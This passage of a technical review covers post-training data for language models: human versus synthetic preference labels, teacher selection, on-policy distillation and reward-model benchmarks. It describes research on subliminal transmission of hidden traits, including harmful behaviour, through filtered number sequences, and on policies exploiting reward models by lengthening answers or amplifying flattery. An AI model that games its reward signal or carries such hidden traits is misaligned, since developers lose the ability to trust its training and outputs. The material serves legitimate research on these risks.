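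This study contains no human labels, so it doesn't contradict the parity result. Both of Lee and colleagues' policies started from the same model, and the comparison between them remains valid. But the critique affects how to interpret the 71% win rate over the starting model, because fine-tuning the small model on PaLM 2 Large's summaries might have produced much of that gain without any preference labels.

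Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but a model may use more computation to compare two long answers than to write one.

### Human and synthetic data at equal cost

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, but they estimated that an AI label cost 6 cents and a human one 67 cents. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) matched the two sources by cost instead. They trained three base models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) on helpfulness and on summarisation, using SFT on the preferred answers and then DPO on the pairs. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, and ran every configuration twice.

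In the synthetic pipeline, an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model wrote the prompts and two candidate answers to each. Qwen3 32B labelled every pair 32 times, and the majority verdict became the label. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged the trained models' answers to 2,048 test prompts against reference answers.

A synthetic example cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarisation. For human examples, the researchers assumed $1.30, based on a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 to probe a model for harmful behaviour. At these prices, $100 buys 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic helpfulness examples.

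Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at every budget from $100 to $1,000. Most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, after which win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

The best human helpfulness data came from HelpSteer3, a 2025 dataset in which annotators compared assistant answers under explicit guidelines. Models trained on up to $1,000 of this data scored close to the untrained baseline. With $13,000 of it (10,000 examples), Llama and Qwen exceeded their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, human data never matched the best synthetic results. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human data, compared with 72% for its best result with synthetic data.

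Qwen's summarisation results show how poorly a small human set can work. The untrained model won 41% of comparisons, and more human data first made it worse:

| Human examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The low-budget result is convincing but unsurprising. With 16 examples per update and two passes through the data, 76 examples give about ten updates in each training stage, while 9,800 give more than 1,200. Ten updates can hardly turn a base model into an assistant. A developer with only 76 human labels would more likely use them to adjust a model that already had some post-training, a setup this study didn't test.

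The exact price of human labels matters less, since Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied it from $1.00 to $1.60. The largest synthetic budget would cover 10,000 human examples only if each cost at most ten cents.

The comparison at $13,000 is harder to interpret because the researchers had no synthetic set at that price. Their helpfulness set of about 105,000 pairs cost $1,070. Nearly 99% of that went on labelling, although a single label from Qwen3 32B matched the majority label 92% of the time on average. A developer with $13,000 could spend 12 cents on each pair and use much stronger models to write and label them. The plateau with synthetic data may therefore reflect the limits of the single 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the pairs, as Banerjee and colleagues suggest.

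### The answers differed as well as the labels

Lee and colleagues changed only the labels, but Banerjee and colleagues also changed the prompts and answers. Those extra changes matter a great deal for summarisation. The human-labelled pairs come from OpenAI's 2020 TL;DR dataset, and models of that period wrote many of the summaries. Tülu 3, which wrote the synthetic summaries, dates from 2024. A policy trained with SFT on the TL;DR set writes like the older models, however good the human labels are.

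The reference answers make this problem worse. The judge compared each new summary with the preferred summary from the TL;DR test set, which comes from the same source as the human training data. A policy that imitated its training data perfectly would write summaries about as good as the references and win about half the time. DPO can raise that win rate by teaching the policy what distinguishes the better summary in each pair. Llama's 59% and Qwen's 53% are roughly what one would expect from good imitation plus a modest gain from the labels.

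The parity study used the same TL;DR preferences, and its human and AI labels produced equally good policies. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in their models, training methods and graders. But it suggests that much of the 13-point gap for Llama comes from who wrote the summaries, and that human preferences may be no worse than AI ones. A cleaner test would have people label the synthetic pairs and Qwen3 32B label the TL;DR pairs, then train on all four combinations of summaries and labels.

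### An AI judge decides the win rates

Banerjee and colleagues checked gpt-oss-20b against two of the paper's authors, who each labelled the same 50 comparisons per task. They also compared it with a newer AI judge on a much larger sample. The table gives raw agreement, with Cohen's kappa in brackets.

| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Author 1 and author 2 | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
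| Author 1 and the judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Author 2 and the judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| The judge and a second AI judge | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

As the paper reports, the judge agrees with each person about as often as the two people agree with each other. But on summarisation, the two people agreed on only 60% of 50 comparisons. The 95% interval for that figure is roughly 46% to 74%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Human verdicts this inconsistent can't establish whether the judge is right.

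The check also can't show whether the judge's mistakes favour one kind of training data, a bias that could create a false gap. Suppose half of the 50 comparisons involve models trained on synthetic data, and the judge scores those models 13 points too high, enough to account for Llama's whole gap on summarisation. Only about three of those 25 verdicts would change, too few to notice.

There is some reason to suspect a tilt. The prompt that Qwen3 32B used to label synthetic summaries and the prompt that gpt-oss-20b used to judge the results ask almost the same question. Both list coverage, accuracy and coherence as criteria, and both play down polished sentences and the poster's tone. The synthetic labels therefore train a policy towards nearly the same written standard that later decides its win rate. The people who labelled the TL;DR pairs in 2020 worked from different instructions. (Preference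 leakage is less of a worry here because the writer, labeller and judge are different models from different developers.)

Length bias probably doesn't explain the result, because models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter answers than those trained on human data on both tasks. On helpfulness, they averaged 82 tokens, compared with 288 for models trained on HelpSteer3. The gaps at low budgets are also too large to be explained by judge bias, since two of the three models trained on up to $1,000 of human summaries almost never won. The ranking at $13,000 is much less certain and needs to be checked by a larger panel of people who don't know which data each model was trained on.

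### Human datasets differ from one another

The three human sources of helpfulness data gave very different results. Models trained on HelpSteer3 improved steadily as the budget increased. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) left all three models below their untrained baselines. Results for Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset were in between, even though the test prompts came from it.

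SHP infers preferences from Reddit scores rather than from labels made for training. It treats a comment as better if it had a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. But Reddit users also upvote jokes and comments that fit a community's norms. Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean the data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, requiring the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score, and using one pair per post. These steps did not close the gap, and the researchers conclude that the problem probably lies in the preference signal.

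Lee and colleagues also tried SHP and found no meaningful improvement from either human or AI labels after correcting for length. If new labels don't help, the comments themselves may also be poor material for training an assistant. In the later study, SFT would have made this problem worse by teaching the models to write like Reddit commenters.

Even with careful annotators, preference labels depend on how researchers collect them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared ratings, where annotators score each answer separately, with rankings, where they choose between two answers. The two methods disagreed on 60% of comparisons for both human and AI annotators, and the choice of method strongly affected how the trained models scored in evaluation. Human feedback therefore varies too much for there to be a single answer to whether AI can replace it.

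### Sending selected items to people

Combining human and AI labels seems natural if human labels are expensive and AI labels are biased. Banerjee and colleagues tried this with a fixed budget of $13,000, spending 95% to 99% on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Synthetic examples are so cheap that a 95/5 split for helpfulness contains about 9,500 human examples and 64,000 synthetic ones, and even a 99/1 split has more synthetic examples than human ones.

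On average, mixtures of human and synthetic data did not beat the better source alone, and in several cases they did worse than both. Llama's summarisation win rate was between 52% and 56% for every mixture, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. Lee and colleagues had also found no benefit from training a summarisation reward model on human and AI labels together. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference wasn't significant.

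*Hybrid Preferences*, by Miranda and colleagues (2025), reports the opposite. Their method chooses which items go to people and which to an AI labeller, and the resulting mix beats either source alone. Lambert says the best mix in this line of work sends hard items to people and most of the rest to AI. He also notes that this work uses broader evaluations that include reasoning.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to find the hard items. An AI model labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. They then sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Labels with strong agreement are usually right, and the method automatically reverses those with strong disagreement. People label pairs from the uncertain region next to the reversed ones, and the researchers retrain the reward model on the improved labels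 and repeat the process.

On the Anthropic and TL;DR datasets, Xu and colleagues report producing labels as accurate as full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human work. Policies trained on these labels with DPO outperformed policies trained on the full set of human labels. This could be because the reward model averages out some of the noise in individual human labels.

The results from the successful and unsuccessful mixtures don't necessarily conflict, because the mixtures used human labels differently. Suppose that an AI labeller gets 2,000 of 10,000 pairs wrong, and the budget covers 700 human labels. If people label pairs at random, they will correct about 140 mistakes. If a selection method finds pairs on which the AI is wrong 60% of the time, they will correct about 420. Adding 700 separate human-labelled examples to the training set instead would correct none of the AI's mistakes.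 Banerjee and colleagues added human data in this last way, and their mixtures also combined answers written in different styles. They name targeted human data as a question for future work.

Routing can miss biases that the AI labeller and the reward model share, because it selects labels that seem doubtful. If the AI labeller always prefers the warm answer to our nervous speaker, the reward model will learn that preference and confidently predict the same labels. Those pairs will look easy, so people will rarely see them. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check a sample from the confident region, but that sample contains less than 0.1% of the data. A random sample of human labels is better for detecting this kind of bias, and the debiased version of DPO that Xia and colleagues proposed requires one. A sensible budget would probably include both random and targeted labels.

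Hard items may also cost more to label. At $1.30 each, 700 labels cost $910, but at $10 each they cost $7,000. A comparison by number of labels would not capture this difference, nor would a cost study that uses one price for every item.

### Gaps in the evidence

The direct comparisons all use small policies. Banerjee and colleagues trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, and Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model in their study. A frontier model might already handle most of what an average labeller can teach, which would make AI labels nearly as good as human ones. Or its remaining faults might be subtle ones that the AI labeller shares and only a careful person would catch. Experiments with small models can't show which is true.

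The tasks also require little expertise. Most people can tell whether a summary matches a Reddit post, but few can judge a treatment plan or a legal argument. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment. This precaution is reasonable, but they didn't test it in their experiments.

Researchers have also mostly reused old human labels. The answer pairs in these studies came from models other than the final policy, sometimes several years older, whereas an AI labeller can label the policy's newest answers within hours. Leading laboratories can buy fresh human labels for their own models' answers, but nobody has published a matched comparison of fresh human and fresh AI labels at those laboratories' scale. Academic results may therefore underestimate what human feedback can do.

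Human grading of the outcome is also rare. The parity study used human graders, but its models date from 2023. The budget study relies on a single AI judge, which is not ideal for testing whether AI can replace human preferences.

Lambert says no study has mapped the balance between human and AI feedback across all domains, and he attributes this to academics' limited access to high-quality human data. He also suggests the laboratories' advantage may come partly from their users' prompts and from implicit feedback in how people use a product. If so, even a perfect comparison of labels on public prompts would leave out part of what makes human data valuable.

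## Training experiments on which model should write the answers

In the summarisation test by Banerjee and colleagues, which models wrote the summaries may have mattered more than who labelled them. Researchers can isolate the writer's effect by having several teachers answer the same prompts and training a separate copy of the same student on each teacher's answers. The strongest model is often not the best teacher.

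### What a student picks up from its teacher

In *WILDCHAT-50M*, Feuer and Hegde (2025) had more than 50 open models answer prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 250,000 conversations from each of six teachers.

| Teacher | AlpacaEval win rate, length-controlled | Instruction following (IFEval) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Mathematics (MATH) |
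|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.0% | 37% | 30% | 6% |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini, 52B | 25.1% | 26% | 29% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9% | 34% | 31% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.1% | 38% | 33% | 4% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 17.3% | 29% | 30% | 3% |
| Command R+, 104B | 13.4% | 28% | 32% | 4% |

The largest teacher, Command R+, produced the student with the lowest win rate. The students' win rates differed by a factor of three, while their knowledge scores were within four points of each other.

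Students copied their teachers' formatting closely. Across 80 test answers, Qwen 2.5 72B used bold type 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama 3.3 70B used it 406 times and its student 331 times. Abilities carried over less reliably. On six benchmarks, the better of these two teachers had the better student only half the time, the rate expected by chance.

Feuer and Hegde conclude that student models easily inherit comprehensiveness, clarity and tone, but gain knowledge and mathematical skill only from data chosen for that purpose. They therefore added about 100,000 exam-style questions and 20,000 algebra problems to Qwen's answers in their training set. The set has 40% as many examples as Tülu 3's SFT data, but the model trained on it did better on average across nine benchmarks.

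Qwen's 41% may partly reflect the judge's bias toward certain formatting, since AlpacaEval corrects for length but not for formatting. Formatting swayed most of the judges in Soumik's tests, though GPT-4o was the least affected, and the judge here was its smaller relative, GPT-4o-mini. On IFEval, where a program checks whether the answer follows the instructions, the students trained on answers from Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B were three points apart, which is within the margin of error.

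Mixing answers from several teachers didn't help, as the resulting student scored about the average of the students trained on each teacher's answers alone. Feuer and Hegde also found that different models' answers were unusually similar. If the models share flaws as well, diverse teachers offer less protection against model collapse.

### Why the strongest teacher may not be the best

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, that a model's size is a poor guide to how well it teaches. They trained five student models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on answers from 20 teacher models. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost every student, and Llama 3.1 70B was a better teacher than Llama 3.1 405B. But one large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, was among the two best teachers.

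GPT-4 did particularly badly as a teacher. One 4-billion-parameter student averaged 5.7% on two AI-judged benchmarks after training on GPT-4's answers and 16.2% after training on Qwen 2.5 72B's. The researchers suspect that the judge disliked GPT-4's shorter answers. If so, the scores are a poor measure of how much the student learned.

Their main explanation is compatibility, which they measure by the student's average loss on the teacher's answers. The loss is high when the untrained student assigns those answers low probability. Gemma 2 2B, for example, learned best from its own post-trained version. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) uses the same idea to save computation. It picks the teacher whose opening tokens have the lowest loss under the student, so developers don't need full worked solutions from every candidate. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) found that in mathematics, a teacher's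 most probable answers were, on average, better training targets than randomly chosen ones.

Compatibility can't be the only criterion, because a student learns little from an answer to which it already assigns high probability. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) finds that the relative value of probable and improbable answers depends on the student's size and the length of training. A developer therefore needs to retest a rule tuned on a small student before using it on a larger one.

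### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

Suppose a student model already gives our nervous speaker better advice than two small models do. The first small model suggests a run-through but explains it badly. The second writes just as badly and only tells the speaker not to worry. SFT on the first answer would teach the student to write badly. DPO responds to the difference between the two answers, so it can reinforce the run-through while their shared bad writing largely cancels out.

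Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that such a gap can improve a student even when neither answer is better than what the student already writes. They took UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and removed answers written by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B Instruct or better. They then trained two Llama models on the rest. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

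| Student | Before training | SFT on the preferred answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The gains are small, but the students got clearly worse when they simply imitated the same preferred answers. In another test, training the 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of the related 3B model raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it on the reverse preference lowered the average to 63.2.

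A deliberately artificial experiment shows both the effect and a risk more clearly. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4, while DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. A preference pair indicates which way to change the answers but not how far. If the preferred answers are slightly more flattering than the rejected ones, a student could similarly become much more flattering than the preferred answers.

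At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and replaced its preference data. The original recipe used answers from models as large as 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always marked the 3B answer as preferred, so they needed no labeller. The resulting model matched Tülu 3 on average across 11 benchmarks, and generating the answers took about 6% as much computation as in the original recipe. The preferred answers still couldn't be much worse than the student's own, but above that threshold the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers mattered most.

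Ai2 later used the idea in Olmo 3 (2025), pairing answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from Qwen3 0.6B. Qwen3 32B was a capable model at the time, so Olmo 3 is better evidence that a large gap helps than that weak answers are enough.

### Training on the student's own answers

In SFT, a student learns to continue text that its teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this difference as the main dividing line between training methods. If a student makes a mistake at 1% of words, about 63% of its 100-word answers contain at least one. The student may never have seen how to recover from these mistakes in the teacher's text, because the teacher makes different ones. On-policy training exposes the student to its own mistakes.

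In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested whether preference training needs such data. Their student, EuroLLM-9B, wrote 64 answers to each prompt in seven languages. They scored the answers with a reward model and paired the best one with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. They then repeated the procedure with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model. The table, calculated from their results, gives the average change across the seven languages after training on all of them together.

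| Training method | EuroLLM's own answers | aya-3B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the highest-scoring answer | 0.0 points | −6.8 points |
| DPO on the pairs | +0.4 points | +0.2 points |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from DPO require on-policy data and that the source of the answers, not their quality, explains the gap. The evidence is weak. The difference under DPO is only 0.2 points, and the models that wrote the answers differed in ability as well as source. In their main runs, they sampled aya-3B at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM at 0.7, so aya-3B's 64 answers probably differed less from one another and made less informative pairs. Delta learning would explain the table just as well, since imitating a weaker model did serious harm and learning from its pairs did none.

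On-policy training may not need new answers at every step. When Zhang and colleagues had the student write new answers throughout training, it did worse on Danish than with a fixed set, though they tried this in only one language. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a fixed set of the model's own candidates matched on-policy reinforcement learning at a fraction of the cost. However, training on a fixed set can only make existing behaviours more or less common.

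### Two ways to measure distance from the teacher

A cleaner test comes from on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and at each token the teacher supplies its own probabilities for what should come next. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and developers can measure the distance between them in two directions:

forward KL = sum over tokens of teacher × log(teacher / student)

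reverse KL = sum over tokens of student × log(student / teacher)

Here "teacher" and "student" stand for the probability that each model gives a token. Forward KL mostly penalises a student for neglecting something the teacher would say, while reverse KL mostly penalises it for saying something the teacher would not. Suppose that the next word of advice can be "practise", "breathe" or "panic":

| | Practise | Breathe | Panic | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
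|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | – | – |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Broad student | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The broad student scores better on forward KL. It covers both good words but often produces "panic". The narrow student almost never produces "breathe", yet it scores better on reverse KL.

Developers usually use reverse KL on text the student wrote and forward KL on text the teacher wrote, so comparing the two methods changes both the source of the text and the KL direction. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the source of the text, the KL direction and the learning rate separately. Their main runs trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students with 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, with three runs per setting.

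The best on-policy setting averaged 72% accuracy and the best off-policy setting 73%. With forward KL, accuracy was between 71% and 73% whichever model wrote the text. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%, and in closer tests on arithmetic it depended heavily on the text's source. Scores for the student's other abilities fell by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and by 11 to 14 points at the higher one, with little difference between on-policy text and text from other sources.

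On-policy text did raise the students' accuracy by 10% to 15% on a harder version of the arithmetic task. That advantage didn't reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning, after which some off-policy students did best.

These results weaken the case for on-policy data, but they come from tasks where answers are typically only 94 to 135 tokens long, so early mistakes have little room to accumulate. On mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL did best, although Piskorz and colleagues ran each setting only once. The students also had at most 1.5 billion parameters. Developers can probably skip on-policy distillation for short answers, but it is still unclear whether they can do so for long chains of reasoning.

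### Errors that reinforcement learning repairs

Developers often filter out worked solutions with mistakes before SFT. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (Misra, Vinod and Dai, 2026) tests how much this matters if reinforcement learning follows. The researchers used OLMo-2-1B, a base model, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program inserted one of six kinds of error into correct solutions, such as a wrong operator or a missing step, and carried its effects through the rest of the solution. They varied the error, its position, the share of damaged solutions and whether the final answer was also wrong. This produced 361 SFT runs, including one on undamaged data.

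After SFT alone, accuracy was 43.6% with correct solutions and an average of 13.8% when every solution was damaged. A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. After reinforcement learning on the original problems, accuracy was about 60% in both cases. The correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning was practically zero.

That correlation is easy to overinterpret because the worst of the damaged runs finished only 1.8 points below the run with correct solutions, leaving very little variation for SFT accuracy to predict. Reinforcement learning evened out the differences between these runs, but this result doesn't show that it would even out others, such as those that arise when a student never learned a necessary method.

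SFT still mattered as preparation for reinforcement learning, which reached only 35.0% without it. After SFT on just eight three-line examples, each containing a wrong sum, reinforcement learning reached 69.3%, higher than after SFT on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues suggest that the model learns the form of a solution from SFT and finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning, and that extensive SFT may limit what it later explores. Their scoring program accepted only answers in an exact format, so part of the jump from 35.0% may come from better formatting.

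They infer that developers may be able to filter reasoning steps less strictly if they check final answers during reinforcement learning. The inference is reasonable for mathematics but rests on one small model and one easy dataset. The approach also requires a reliable check, which open-ended prompts lack, and a reward model might share the errors that SFT introduced. If SFT is the last stage of training, the fall from 43.6% to 13.8% is a good argument for filtering.

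### What quality filters can miss

A filter that examines answers individually can't tell whether they are all alike. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, cite a dataset of GPT-4 stories in which 59% begin "Once upon a time". They also report that GPT-5.5, when asked for a random city, repeatedly names Valparaíso in Chile. They measure diversity as

e^H / number of valid answers

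where H is the entropy of the model's valid answers. The numerator is the number of equally common answers that would be just as unpredictable. If there are 100 good pieces of advice for our speaker, and a teacher gives the same one 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99, the numerator is about 2.2 and diversity is 2.2%. Every answer would still pass the filter.

Raising the temperature helps only to a limited extent. Across 14 models, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that rare but valid words were mixed in with invalid ones, so settings that recovered the valid words also let in invalid ones. Larger models were only slightly better. In the open-ended tests, an AI judge decided which answers were valid and may have excluded some unusual but good ones.

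Training choices also affect diversity. Piskorz and colleagues' forward-KL and reverse-KL students had similar accuracy on a single attempt, but the forward-KL students were more likely to solve a problem at least once in ten attempts. Xu, Jiang and colleagues got better students by sampling the teacher at a higher temperature. But when they used a reward model to keep the best of five answers, their 4-billion-parameter student scored only about 0.2 points higher than when they kept one at random.

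A filter can also miss traits that aren't visible in any answer. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They kept only plain numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a second experiment, the teacher had learned harmful behaviour from insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for control models.

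The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also prove that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher. These results suggest that statistical patterns specific to the base model transmit the trait, not the meaning of the numbers. The experiments are artificial, since the students trained only on numbers, and a normal training set might dilute the signal.

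The safest protection against passing on hidden traits is a teacher with a different base model, but this conflicts with the evidence on compatibility. Gemma 2 2B learned best from its own post-trained version, and hidden traits can pass between models that share a base model. A developer who uses such a teacher needs to test its behaviour as well as the answers it writes.

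## Whether reward-model benchmark scores predict the trained model

A developer could choose a reward model for reinforcement learning by training a policy with each candidate and comparing the results, but this takes a lot of compute. Running a benchmark takes far less. RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark, takes about eight minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

The original RewardBench (2024) tests how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists successors that cover long documents, mathematics, images and individual users' preferences.

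Developers want a reward model's benchmark score to predict how well it will do in best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to train the language model, so the reward model soon has to grade answers unlike the ones the language model wrote at the start.

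### When a higher reward means a worse answer

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the truth, which they called the gold score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Two simple curves fitted the results:

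gold gain from best-of-n = d × (α − β × d)

gold gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Larger reward models and more training data generally gave better curves.

If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. Picking the best of 16 answers gives a d of only about 1.35, and reaching the peak would take about 1,400 answers. Best-of-n sampling therefore rarely goes far enough to lower the gain, but reinforcement learning can keep moving the policy for as long as training continues.

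*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still finds over-optimization when it compares reward models of different sizes in the same training recipe. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, which also produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts with an AI judge. However, a higher RewardBench score didn't reliably mean a better Arena-Hard result. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more.

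### RewardBench 2 and the policies trained to test it

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark and checked it against both uses. (Lambert co-authored both versions.) It has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

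A typical prompt in the last area asks for a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without strongly preferring red to green. This tests the spacing of the scores as well as their order, which matters because training can still be slow with a reward model that ranks answers perfectly.

In the best-of-n test, Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model with no preference training, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick among them. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its picks. The researchers chose a weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got most of the 16 right, so it mattered little which answer a reward model picked. The correlation might therefore be lower for current assistants.

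They then trained the same model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column of the table gives each trained model's average on nine benchmarks. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1, and a version that Ai2 had trained with DPO scored 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
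| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Very bad reward models produced bad policies, but above a fairly low threshold, a higher benchmark score did not predict a better policy. Across the top eight reward models in the first row, the benchmark score falls from 68.5 to 55.5 while the policies' scores stay between 59.5 and 60.7, and the lowest-scoring reward model of the eight produced the best policy.

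Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy quality is 0.72, but this depends almost entirely on one reward model, with a score of 6.1, that no developer would use. Without it, the correlation is 0.21. Among the nine in the first row, the correlation is −0.26, although nine policies this similar can't establish a negative relationship either.

Seventeen policies are too few to measure a moderate correlation well. The standard method converts the correlation r to z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.5 and n = 17, z is 0.55 and the standard error is 0.27. Converting back gives a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be near zero or quite strong. Narrowing the interval to about ±0.1 would take roughly 220 reward models.

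The experiment may also understate the differences between reward models. For each one, Malik and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint from any point in training. That checkpoint corresponds to the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues found. Two reward models could have equally high peaks even if the policy trained with one of them collapses soon afterwards, and a developer who can't measure true quality during training wouldn't know when to stop.

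### Why lineage matters

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy was an early version of Tülu 3, which has the same base model but different post-training. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. They found the same pattern with other reward-model benchmarks.

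The cause is less clear. Reward models slightly favour text from the model they started from, but the three Llama reward models were also the best at picking among 16 answers from this policy, so they could evidently judge its answers before training began. They may have failed once training changed those answers.

Another possible explanation is that the reward models' scores had a different spread. The penalty coefficient β for moving away from the starting model is fixed, so doubling the spread of the scores halves the penalty relative to the reward. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama runs with β reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained, but they tested only a fairly small change in one direction.

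*RewardBench 2* advises developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and use it on their own model, instead of using the finished reward model. This is more work, and not every developer does it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes all the rewards in its last stage from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model that scores 78.4 on RewardBench 2, and adds a length penalty.

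Part of the problem may be that accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Misranking two answers that the policy almost never writes has little effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors do no harm to this kind of training and some even help, and proposes weighting each error by the harm it does. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, the weighted score usually tracked the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

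### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes out its reasons before it chooses an answer, so researchers can grade the reasons as well as the choice. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user has frozen during a presentation. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic answer has bullet points. A policy trained on that judgment could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

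Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if the choice is right and the reason matches a reference explanation:

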